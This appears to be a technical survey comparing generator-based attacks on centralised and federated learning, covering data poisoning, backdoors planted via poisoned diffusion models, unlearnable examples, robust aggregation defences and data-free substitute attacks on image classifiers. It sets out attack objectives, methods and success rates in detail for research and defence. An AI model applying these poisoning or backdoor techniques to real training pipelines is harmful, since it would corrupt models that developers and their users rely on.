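# Attacks that use generative models against centralised and federated learning, compared by goal

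## Federated learning, generators and the goals of an attacker

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. An attacker can spoil the model during training by adding bad examples to the data. With access only to the finished model, an attacker can look for inputs that it gets wrong or probe it for traces of its private training data. Researchers have built attacks of all these kinds around a generator, a second neural network that turns random noise or an existing sample into a synthetic sample. The attacker trains the generator on feedback from another model, and the choice of feedback depends on the attacker's goal.

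In centralised learning, one party holds all the data and trains the model. In federated learning, the data stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals, which send a server only their updates to a shared model. This gives the data some protection, but it also lets every client influence the model.

### One federated round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". The Google team's motivating examples were phone keyboards and photo collections, which provide useful training data but also contain passwords, messages and private pictures.

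Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, meaning the full set of weights. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data, for one pass or several, and sends back the result. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the global model for the next round. The standard averaging rule, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), gives more weight to clients with more data:

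$$w(t+1)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n_1+\dots+n_K}\,w_i(t+1)$$

Here $w_i(t+1)$ are the weights that client $i$ sends back and $n_i$ is its number of training samples. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on poisoning federated learning without data, takes the sum over the $K$ clients that submit in a given round, since some are usually offline. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 samples, their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they send 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for some parameter, its new value is 0.8.

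The formula does not limit how far one client can pull the average. If the third client sends −50 instead of 0.5, the new value is −29.5. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but considered the problem beyond the scope of their paper.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot inspect them for signs of tampering. In ordinary federated learning, each client also has what *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) calls client-side knowledge: its own data, its own local model, and full access to the global model's weights. An outsider attacking a commercial model would usually have to work hard to get those weights.

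Some federated systems are easier to join as a client than others. In "cross-silo" systems, the clients are a few organisations with a lot of data each. "Cross-device" systems have many small clients, often phones, and may let anyone join. In both, clients' data tend to differ in distribution. For example, one person may photograph dogs and another receipts. Experimenters often imitate this data heterogeneity by splitting a dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution. The lower the distribution's parameter, the more the clients' data differ.

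### Loss, generators and discriminators

For each image, a classifier with ten classes returns ten probabilities that add up to one. Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\sum_c y_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ and $y_c$ is the share that the label assigns to it. When the label assigns a share of 1 to one class, the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

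Honest training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can, for example, hold the weights fixed and change the image until the loss rises, or choose a false label and lower the loss for that label. Many attacks on classifiers consist of choosing what to hold fixed, what to change and whether to raise or lower the loss.

A generator allows the attacker to do this for a whole stream of samples at once. The best-known way to train one comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator $G$ takes a vector of random noise $z$ and returns a sample $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training sets them against each other over one quantity:

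$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real samples a probability near one, and the second is high when $D$ gives synthetic samples a probability near zero. Training updates $D$ to increase the sum and $G$ to decrease the second term by producing samples that $D$ classifies as real. Each round consists of one or more updates to $D$ followed by one to $G$. Early in training, $D$ gives nearly all synthetic samples a probability near zero and the second term provides hardly any gradient for $G$, so in practice one can train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

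In theory, the best discriminator for a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$ outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. The generator does best when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$, at which point the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the objective equals $-\log 4$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for functions of unlimited capacity, but real networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the objective for real networks is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the usual conditions for convergence do not hold.

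The generator needs only a gradient from the discriminator, which matters for attacks because any differentiable model that scores samples can supply one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the discriminator as a statistical test that supplies a training signal. Backpropagation carries this signal, as a gradient, from the discriminator's output through the synthetic sample into the generator's weights. The discriminator is already a classifier, since Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its objective is the log-likelihood of a two-way label, real or generated, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

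A ten-class classifier can therefore serve as the discriminator. A federated client receives such a classifier every round, trained on other people's real data that the client has never seen. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use the global model's parameters as the discriminator's parameters.

The drawback of this substitution is that a classifier scores an image by class and has no output for whether the image is real, so an image can score very highly as a shoe and still look like static to a person. A generator that learns only from such scores may produce, at best, a class representative, which is a sample typical of the class that need not resemble any single training record. This matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to see private photographs, but perhaps not at all to one who wants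 to wreck the model. The method also needs the weights, or some replacement for them, because an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers gets no gradient directly.

### What the attacker wants

A poisoning attack corrupts the data or model updates used in training. An evasion attack alters only the inputs to a trained model so that it misclassifies them. A privacy attack tries to learn something about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record or what one client's records look like, and need not cause any errors.

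The word "inference" is used in two senses here. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues place evasion in the inference phase in that sense. Huang and colleagues use "inference time" for attacks that infer private data. The timing of an attack is a poor guide to its goal, since a client can try to extract other clients' data during training. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues sort attacks by whether they damage the model or the privacy of the data. They add that insiders can usually do both, while outsiders are mostly limited to attacking privacy.

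Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model they are meant to harm. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy overall, and Huang and colleagues liken it to a denial-of-service attack, which a company might launch to keep a competitor from getting a usable model. A targeted attack aims to cause chosen errors while the rest of the model keeps working. An example from Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues is a driving system that takes stop signs for speed limits. In one common form, the backdoor, the error appears only when the input carries a trigger that the attacker has picked. These aims call for different kinds of caution. Since a targeted attacker wants the model to go into use with the fault inside it, the overall accuracy has to stay good. An untargeted attacker needs the accuracy to fall, and so has to worry mainly about getting bad updates past the server. (Huang and colleagues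 list free-riding as a further aim of attackers: taking the global model without contributing data or computation.)

The attacker must also choose what to corrupt. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training samples or their labels, and training then proceeds as usual. Swapping labels is the simplest version. "Clean-label" attacks keep the labels correct and make small changes to the samples, which are harder to spot. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update, for example by reversing the sign of the gradient before sending it.

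Centralised learning has no client updates, so an attacker can tamper only with the data. In federated learning an attacker can poison either the data or the update, but the server receives only the update. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that poisoned data do their harm by inducing a malicious update. A data poisoner can send only an update that training on some dataset would produce, whereas a model poisoner can send any vector of numbers. Many attacks combine the two methods. The attacker makes false samples, trains on them, and then scales up the resulting update so that it counts for more in the average.

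### How a server can defend the average

In the literature on defences, a client is "Byzantine" if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no update rule based on a linear combination of the clients' vectors, such as a weighted average, tolerates even one Byzantine client. Where such clients are expected, servers therefore use robust aggregation rules, which discard or dampen unusual updates. Below, $n$ is the number of updates in a round and $f$ is the number of malicious updates the server is designed to tolerate.

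Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest updates (itself included), then averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=1$, the rule is plain Krum, which keeps only one update.

Trimmed mean and median work on each model parameter separately rather than on whole updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the trimmed mean as the average of the values left after the server drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter.

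In Bulyan, as described in *FedGraM* (2025), the server repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select a set of plausible updates. For each parameter, it then averages only the selected values closest to their median. Bulyan assumes $n \geq 4f+3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). In a round of ten clients, this assumption allows for at most one attacker.

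Bareilles and colleagues measure the protection such rules give by the worst-case value of the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. When $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no rule can get this ratio below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for two malicious clients out of ten. In that case, their formulas put the ratio between 1.3 and 4.4 for multi-Krum averaging eight of the ten updates. They were also the first to prove that multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years.

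The amount by which an attacker's update can deviate is thus a multiple of the spread among honest clients' updates. When the honest clients' data differ widely, so do their updates, and a harmful update is harder to distinguish from them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues likewise report that median and trimmed-mean rules often become less effective on heterogeneous data.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the clients' combined update. This protects privacy but hides the individual updates that robust aggregation rules such as multi-Krum compare. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) is one attempt to combine privacy with robustness, using a secure aggregation scheme built on multi-Krum.

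### Where the comparison comes from

Huang and colleagues wrote in a single sentence of their related-work section that other attacks had also used a generator, but "for highly different scenarios or goals". They listed three goals: attacking centralised learning, attacking privacy, and mimicking typical samples of the other participants' training data to carry out targeted attacks. They gave two citations for each goal and did not discuss them further.

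The label "centralised learning" is broader than the two papers cited for it. Those papers, from 2021 and 2022, concern evasion attacks, in which the attacker gives adversarial inputs to a model that someone else has already trained. Using a generator to poison a centrally held training set is also an attack on centralised learning, but it has a different purpose and requires different access. The two papers cited for targeted attacks, from 2019 and 2021, share several authors, and both use GANs to poison federated learning.

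According to Huang and colleagues, no existing attack worked for an attacker who had no data and could not read the other clients' updates. Of the four earlier untargeted attacks in their comparison, one needs those updates, and the other three need either the updates or real data from which to make substitutes. Both are hard to get, because clients send their updates only to the server, possibly over encrypted channels, and an attacker may have no way of getting suitable records for a specialised task such as classifying a rare disease.

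Huang and colleagues address the objection that if anyone can join a federated system, anyone can presumably have data for it. They give the example of a medical study that recruits openly and lets patients take part anonymously, so that an attacker can join without being a patient and cannot tell which clients to corrupt. They also argue that collecting data takes effort even where it is possible, and that an attacker who can skip this step can automate the attack and run it against many systems. The second argument seems stronger because it does not depend on finding a task where data are scarce.

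The gap is fairly narrow. Huang and colleagues present their attack, DFA, as the first data-free untargeted attack on federated learning, but the evasion papers they cite had already described attacks that need no training data in the centralised setting. An attacker without data in a federated system also has a good deal to work with, because the server delivers the current global model every round. From that model, the attacker can learn the number of classes, the size of the expected input and how the model classifies any image.

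## Generators that poison a centrally held training set

Tampering with a centrally held training set can be practical when the data come from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

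The share of the training set that an attack has to change is a good guide to how practical the attack is. Among attacks that use generators, this share has ranged from 0.004% to 100%. Most of these attackers also have some of the real training data, and often all of it.

### Why good poison is slow to compute

The attacker wants to choose poison data $D_p$ so that a model trained on them, along with the rest of the training set $D$, does badly on clean data. This is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

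$$\max_{D_p}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)$$

The part after "where" is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest loss on the poisoned set. The first part is the attacker's choice of poison, which depends on the outcome of that training. As written, the formula describes an untargeted attacker, who maximises the loss on clean data. A targeted attacker would instead minimise the loss for a chosen wrong answer.

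*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) traces this two-level formulation to a 2012 attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The optimal weights of such models satisfy known equations, which an attacker can use to calculate how the weights would shift if a poison point moved. This is much harder for deep networks, because their weights result from thousands of training steps and an exact gradient for the poison would have to be computed back through all of them.

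Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, reduced the inner problem to a single training step on one poison image $x_p$. By the chain rule, the effect of that image on the loss for normal data is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{normal}}}{\partial x_p}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{normal}}}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}$$

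where $w$ are the network's weights, $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $L_p$ is the loss on the poison. The last factor is a second derivative, which Yang and colleagues considered too difficult to calculate directly. They measured the effect by brute force instead, changing one value in the image slightly, recording how the loss on normal data moved, and going on to the next value. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 values. One from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. The attacker has to go through all of them to improve one poison image by one step. In the slowest setting, a single finished CIFAR-10 poison took 3,448 seconds, or nearly an hour.

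### An autoencoder in place of the gradient

Yang and colleagues' solution was to train a generator to make the changes. Their generator is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. It takes a normal image with a false label, such as a 5 labelled 6, and returns an altered version. The target network then takes one training step on that version, and the attacker measures the network's loss on a group of normal images. If the loss has risen since the previous attempt, the attempt counts as good, and this reward weights the gradient passed back to the autoencoder. This gradient is taken with respect to the normal images rather than the poison, so it is only a substitute for the derivative above. But each attempt now needs only one update of the target network, however many pixels the image has.

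In the best case, where the attacker measured the loss on 1,000 normal images, the time to make one CIFAR-10 poison fell from 3,448 seconds to 14.4 (239 times faster). With ten MNIST images, the two methods took almost the same time (3.84 and 4.18 seconds).

The autoencoder, the faster method, did less damage on MNIST. With 1,000 normal images, the slow method cut the target network's accuracy from 96.82% to 8.84%, while the autoencoder cut it to 16.59%. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy started at 71.20%, the corresponding figures were 20.51% and 20.74%, so the autoencoder did almost as much damage as the slow method.

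These figures come from attacks on a very exposed victim. The attacker knows the network's structure and exact weights, has a training set, and can insert any image with any label. The MNIST target was a small two-layer network that kept training on whatever arrived, one poisoned image at a time. Yang and colleagues concede that regularly retraining a much larger network could weaken the attack.

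The poison was also easy to spot because mislabelled images produce a high loss when they enter training. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST test, the smallest loss from a poisoned image exceeded the largest from a normal one. They proposed a monitor that counts high losses and checks the model's accuracy when there are too many. An attacker needs poison that looks normal, preferably with correct labels, to get past such a monitor.

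### Noise that the classifier learns instead of the image

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, left every label correct and allowed only small changes to each image, but changed every image in the training set. Their method, Deep Confuse, uses an encoder-decoder network $g_\xi$ that takes a clean image and returns a pattern of noise to add to it. The objective is the two-level problem again, except that the attacker now chooses the generator's weights $\xi$ rather than individual poison points:

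$$\max_{\xi}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),y)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\xi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+g_\xi(x)),y)$$

The classifier trains on noisy images, and the generator is trained to raise that classifier's loss on clean ones. The bound $\|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ prevents any pixel from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Feng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.032 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for ImageNet photographs and 0.3 for MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the MNIST setting allows a change of nearly a third of the range from black to white, which is probably visible.

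Updating the two networks in turn, as in a GAN, did not converge. Feng and colleagues therefore separated the updates. First they train a fresh classifier on the noisy data with the generator fixed, and record the classifier's weights at every step. Then they go back through the record. At each recorded point $\theta_i$ they calculate where one more training step on the current noisy data would lead,

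$$\theta'=\theta_i-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),y)$$

and change the generator so as to raise the loss of $\theta'$ on the clean image. This is the pseudo-update: its result, $\theta'$, serves only to train the generator, and the classifier never adopts it. The procedure then starts again with a new classifier. The gradient for the generator passes through one training step, so it contains the same kind of second derivative that Yang and colleagues had avoided. Automatic differentiation can supply it.

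Feng and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. The ImageNet task had only two classes, bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish.

| Task | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after altered training | Chance | Accuracy on the noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32% | 0.25% | 10% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.28% | 28.77% | 10% | 72.98% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% | 93.00% |

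On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance, though this figure is rough because there were only 100 test images and the standard deviation was 11 points. On MNIST, accuracy was 0.25%. A classifier that had learned nothing would get about 10% right, so this one must have learned something that reliably leads to wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues gave a classifier trained on the altered images only the noise that the generator had made for each test image, without the image itself. On MNIST, the classifier named the class of the missing image 95% of the time. The noise therefore carries the label, and the classifier had learned to rely on noise that clean test images lack. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the near-linear behaviour of deep networks makes them prone to this. Random forests and support vector machines trained on the altered MNIST images also did badly, so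 the effect was not limited to the network used to train the generator.

The attacker can choose the errors by making a small change to the objective. Feng and colleagues assigned each digit a wrong label (1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and so on) and trained the generator to lower the loss for that label. The resulting classifier gave the assigned wrong answer for 79.7% of test images. Its accuracy was 1.48%, so this is not a targeted attack in the usual sense, where the model still classifies other inputs correctly.

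Feng and colleagues consider an organisation that releases its own internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipients to build a good model from them. As the owner of the data, this poisoner controls the entire training set, which would be a lot to assume of an intruder.

### Trading damage against detection

Muñoz-González and colleagues had a more conventional attacker in mind, one who can replace part of a training set and has to get past a filter. Their model, pGAN, adds a third network to the usual two. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into a poison image that carries a label of the attacker's choice, such as 5. The discriminator $D$ tries to tell these images from genuine 5s. The classifier $C$ stands in for the victim and trains on a mixture in which a fraction $\lambda$ is poison. The objective combines two quantities. $V$ is the ordinary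 GAN objective, restricted to the class that the attacker imitates, and $W$ is the classifier's training loss with the sign reversed:

$$W=-\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\mathcal{L}_C(G(z))]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[\mathcal{L}_C(x)]\big)$$

The full objective is

$$\min_{G}\max_{D,C}\;\alpha V+(1-\alpha)W$$

Maximising $W$ over $C$ is normal training. The generator lowers both quantities by making images that the discriminator labels as genuine and the classifier misclassifies.

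When the weight $\alpha$ is 1, the classifier drops out, leaving a standard GAN that produces ordinary 5s. When $\alpha$ is 0, nothing makes the poison look genuine. Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated the effect of $\alpha$ with two overlapping clouds of points. As they lowered $\alpha$ from 1, the poison moved from the middle of the cloud it was imitating towards the overlap, where the classifier is least certain. At $\alpha=0$, the poison fell outside both clouds.

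pGAN is cheaper than a true two-level attack because it solves an easier problem. The generator directly affects only the first term of $W$, the loss on the poison itself. It therefore gets credit for images that the current classifier finds hard to fit, whether or not fitting them would damage accuracy on clean data. In Deep Confuse, by contrast, the generator's gradient comes from the clean loss after a training step.

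In the main experiments, a classifier had to distinguish 3s from 5s, and the poison was labelled 5. The defender trained outlier filters on 500 trusted images of each class. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 40% of the training set poisoned, the error rose from 2.5% to over 12%. The poison replaced genuine 5s, so in a balanced set about four fifths of the images labelled 5 were poison. The filters helped little. For every $\alpha$ from 0.1 upwards, they rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator avoided the sparse regions where unusual genuine digits lie. Many of the poison images looked like a cross between a 3 and a 5.

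The damage is modest for so much poison, and it was smaller still on a similar task with sneakers and ankle boots. With 20% poison, the gap between clean and poisoned classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 10,000. Untargeted poisoning of this kind seems a poor way to harm a model trained on plenty of data.

For the targeted version, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the generator against a classifier of 3s and 5s only, then used its output to poison a classifier of all ten digits that had 10,000 training images. With 4% poison, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1% while overall error increased only slightly, which fits the usual sense of a targeted attack.

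Both versions assume the attacker knows the training data, the features, the loss function and the model. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this unrealistic in most practical scenarios but defend it as a worst case. An attacker who knows less could train against a substitute classifier, since poisoned data often works on models other than the one it was made for.

### Unlearnable examples

This line of work has since focused mainly on data owners who do not want others to train on the data they release. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed that people add invisible noise to their photographs before posting them, so that a company that scrapes the pictures cannot train a useful model on them. (The first author is not the Huang of *Fabricated Flips*.) This is technically untargeted poisoning, though researchers in this area call the poisoner the defender.

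The noise does the reverse of what one might expect. An evasion attacker changes an image to raise the model's loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues lower it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Both levels now minimise the same loss, so this "min-min" problem is much easier than the one Feng and colleagues faced. If an image's loss is already near zero, training on it hardly changes the weights. Yang and colleagues' monitor, which flags unusually high losses, would presumably miss such images. The original method has no generator network and adjusts the noise $\delta$ directly by gradient steps, but later versions use a generator again.

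On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fell from 94.77% to 19.93% when every training image carried its own noise, and from 94.95% to 16.42% when all images in a class shared one noise pattern. Accuracy fell this far only when every image carried noise. With noise on 80% of them, it was 86.85%. A model trained only on the remaining 20% reached 84.30%, so the noisy images added very little but did not stop the model from learning from the clean ones.

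The method therefore fails as an attack on a model's overall accuracy when a fifth of the data are clean, but it is more promising for one person's privacy. Huang, Ma and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition set that also contained 10,525 other people. The trained model recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. However, a model that had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person still worked well on the 50, because it could learn from the other 10,525 people what distinguishes one face from another.

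A determined trainer can also remove much of the protection. One way is adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each image to raise the loss before learning from it. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that this brought accuracy back to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) replied with a three-level problem, min-min-max, in which the noise has to keep the loss low even after the trainer's perturbation. Other researchers then found further countermeasures. UEraser combines adversarial training with data augmentation, which varies the images during training, and LUE uses a diffusion model to clean the noise out of the images. (A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.)

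*DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of noise against these countermeasures. The figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, so a low figure means the protection held.

| Training data | Adversarial training | UEraser | LUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 86.92% | 92.78% | 91.17% |
| Original noise (2021) | 76.95% | 90.23% | 90.33% |
| Robust noise (2022) | 64.64% | 87.39% | 89.57% |
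| Stable noise (2024) | 46.85% | 81.56% | 89.29% |
| DiffUE (2026) | 17.11% | 14.19% | 33.97% |

LUE undid nearly all the protection of the three older methods, but DiffUE held up much better. DiffUE uses a diffusion autoencoder, which separates an image into a code for its general content and another for fine detail. Without changing the autoencoder, it searches for a small change to the content code that brings the loss of a stand-in classifier near zero. This shifts the image's lighting or tone instead of adding static, so filters that clean up pixels have less to remove. In a study with 56 photographers, artists and social media creators, the altered pictures scored 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.90 for the originals. DiffUE's result may not hold for long, since all the countermeasures in the table are older than it and the three methods above it were also improvements or firsts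 in their time.

Pretrained models are a more basic problem. Most published tests train the victim's network from scratch, but people often start with one that has already learned general visual features from another dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that such networks mostly learn the real content rather than the noise. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original noise and 74.46% with the robust version, compared with 84.10% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the original noise made practically no difference (55.53%, compared with 55.73% on clean images).

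Li and colleagues' own method, BAIT, goes back to an encoder-decoder generator and to a problem whose two levels really differ:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i)$$

Here $i$ is the true class of an image, say dog, and $j$ is another class, say cat. In the inner problem, the network trains on dog images with the dog noise added and the label "dog". In the outer problem, adding the cat noise to a dog image must make the same network classify it as a cat. The noise must therefore be strong enough to outweigh both the image itself and what the network had already learned about dogs. Li and colleagues look several training steps ahead before each change to the noise, which extends the idea behind Deep Confuse's pseudo-update.

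With BAIT, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far above the 10% expected by chance, but 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. GUE, an earlier generator-based method, held ResNet-18 to 23.17% on CIFAR-10 but let the larger ResNet-50 reach 71.42%. Protection that works on one network may not work on a larger one in the same family, and people who post photographs cannot choose which network a scraper uses.

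Generators are now common in this field. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial methods, lists several, including one from 2025 that makes unlearnable examples from text descriptions.

### Poison made with diffusion models

Targeted attackers, by contrast, have moved towards using very small amounts of poison. Most of their methods slightly alter ordinary images. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that some starting images are much better suited to this than others, and that an attacker could generate suitable ones.

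They build on gradient matching, a way round the two-level problem. Suppose the attacker wants the trained model to assign a particular test image $x'$ the wrong label $y'$. Training on that pair would do it, but the attacker cannot put a mislabelled copy of the image into the training set without risking discovery. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images so that they push the weights in a similar direction. For a single poison image this means minimising

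$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y')\big)$$

on a substitute model. The expression is zero when the two gradients point the same way.

Souri and colleagues use this quantity to guide the diffusion process, leaving the generator's weights fixed. At each denoising step, one gradient steers the image towards its intended class, and a second, much weaker one steers it towards a good match. A standard poisoning method then makes further small changes to the finished images, and the attacker keeps the ones with the lowest poisoning loss. People shown the generated images without these final changes agreed with the intended label 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images.

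Guided diffusion made the model misclassify one chosen image more often than Witches' Brew, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, 25 poison images (0.05% of the training set) succeeded 30% of the time with guided diffusion and never with Witches' Brew. With 50 images, the rates were 70% and 20%. On ImageNet, 50 images (about 0.004% of the training set) succeeded 50% of the time with guided diffusion and never with Witches' Brew. Those 50 images are a smaller share of the training set than the 0.01% of LAION-400M that someone could have controlled through expired domains. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials, so they are probably rough.

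The same approach works for backdoors. With 50 poison images on CIFAR-10, the trigger caused the intended error 47.71% of the time, compared with 29.11% for the best earlier method. Souri and colleagues write that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. That seems overstated, because Spectral Signatures, a defence that discards training images whose internal features look unusual, cut the backdoor's success rate to 16.21% and lowered the model's accuracy by about two points. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, had no effect.

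Although the attack uses only a tiny amount of poison, the attacker has to train a diffusion model on the same kind of data as the victim's, using all or most of the training set. Souri and colleagues list this as a limitation and ask whether a general text-to-image model could be used instead. Poisoners have so far usually needed to know the training data well in order to change very little of it, whereas attacks on finished models can work without any training data.

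In more recent attacks, the attacker never has to touch the victim's dataset, because the victim generates the poisoned images. Many developers now enlarge their training sets with images from a diffusion model. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which this model is corrupt. It produces correct images for every prompt, but those of one class carry a hidden trigger, and any classifier trained on them learns the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) evaluates a similar attack on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the output of poisoned diffusion models. In one version, the diffusion model adds a small magenta square to its images of a single class and changes nothing else. The labels are all correct, and the classifier learns to associate the square with that class.

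## Generators that attack a centrally trained model without its data

Huang and colleagues cite two evasion papers as attacks on centralised learning. Zhang, Benz, Karjauv and Kweon (2021) wrote about universal perturbations made without data, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) about an efficient way to attack a model using only its outputs. Both attacks are "data-free", meaning the attacker has none of the model's training data, but neither is a poisoning attack. The attacker needs a substitute for that data, usually a very large number of outputs from the model under attack (the victim).

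### One change for every image

An adversarial input is normally an image with a small change calculated for that image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small changes that makes a model misclassify most images the attacker adds it to. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argues that only universal perturbations suit an attacker who knows nothing about the data, not even its type or the number of classes, because the pattern does not depend on the image.

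An attacker without data needs an objective that does not refer to any images. An early method, GD-UAP, searches for a pattern that corrupts the features a network extracts at several of its layers, according to Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *DST*. If the features are badly corrupted, the classification is likely to go wrong, whatever the task. The attacker needs to see inside a network to do this. If the victim's layers are hidden, the attacker has to use another network and hope that the pattern also works on the victim's.

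### Training a substitute without real images

Companies often offer a model through an online interface that returns only a probability for every class or just the most likely label, so an attacker cannot compute the model's gradient directly. The attacker can instead train a substitute, a second classifier that imitates the victim and whose weights the attacker has. Adversarial inputs made on one model often fool another, which is known as transfer. According to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers with hidden weights, how often transfer happens depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are.

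Earlier attackers trained the substitute on real images that they had sent to the victim for labelling. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST* (short for data-free substitute training), used a generator instead and believed they were the first to manage without any real data. Their generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $x=G(z)$. The attacker sends the image to the victim $T$, records the answer, and trains the substitute $S$ to give the same one. An update to the generator then makes the two models disagree more, and the cycle starts again with new images. Wang and colleagues write the two opposed objectives in their simplest form:

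$$\mathcal{L}_S=d\big(T(x),S(x)\big)\qquad\qquad\mathcal{L}_G=-d\big(T(x),S(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two models' outputs. Training lowers both losses, so the substitute's outputs move towards the victim's while the generator learns to produce images on which they still differ. The substitute would learn very little from images on which the models already agree.

The generator is trained on the difference between the victim model's output and the substitute's. Unlike in an ordinary GAN, neither loss trains it to produce realistic images.

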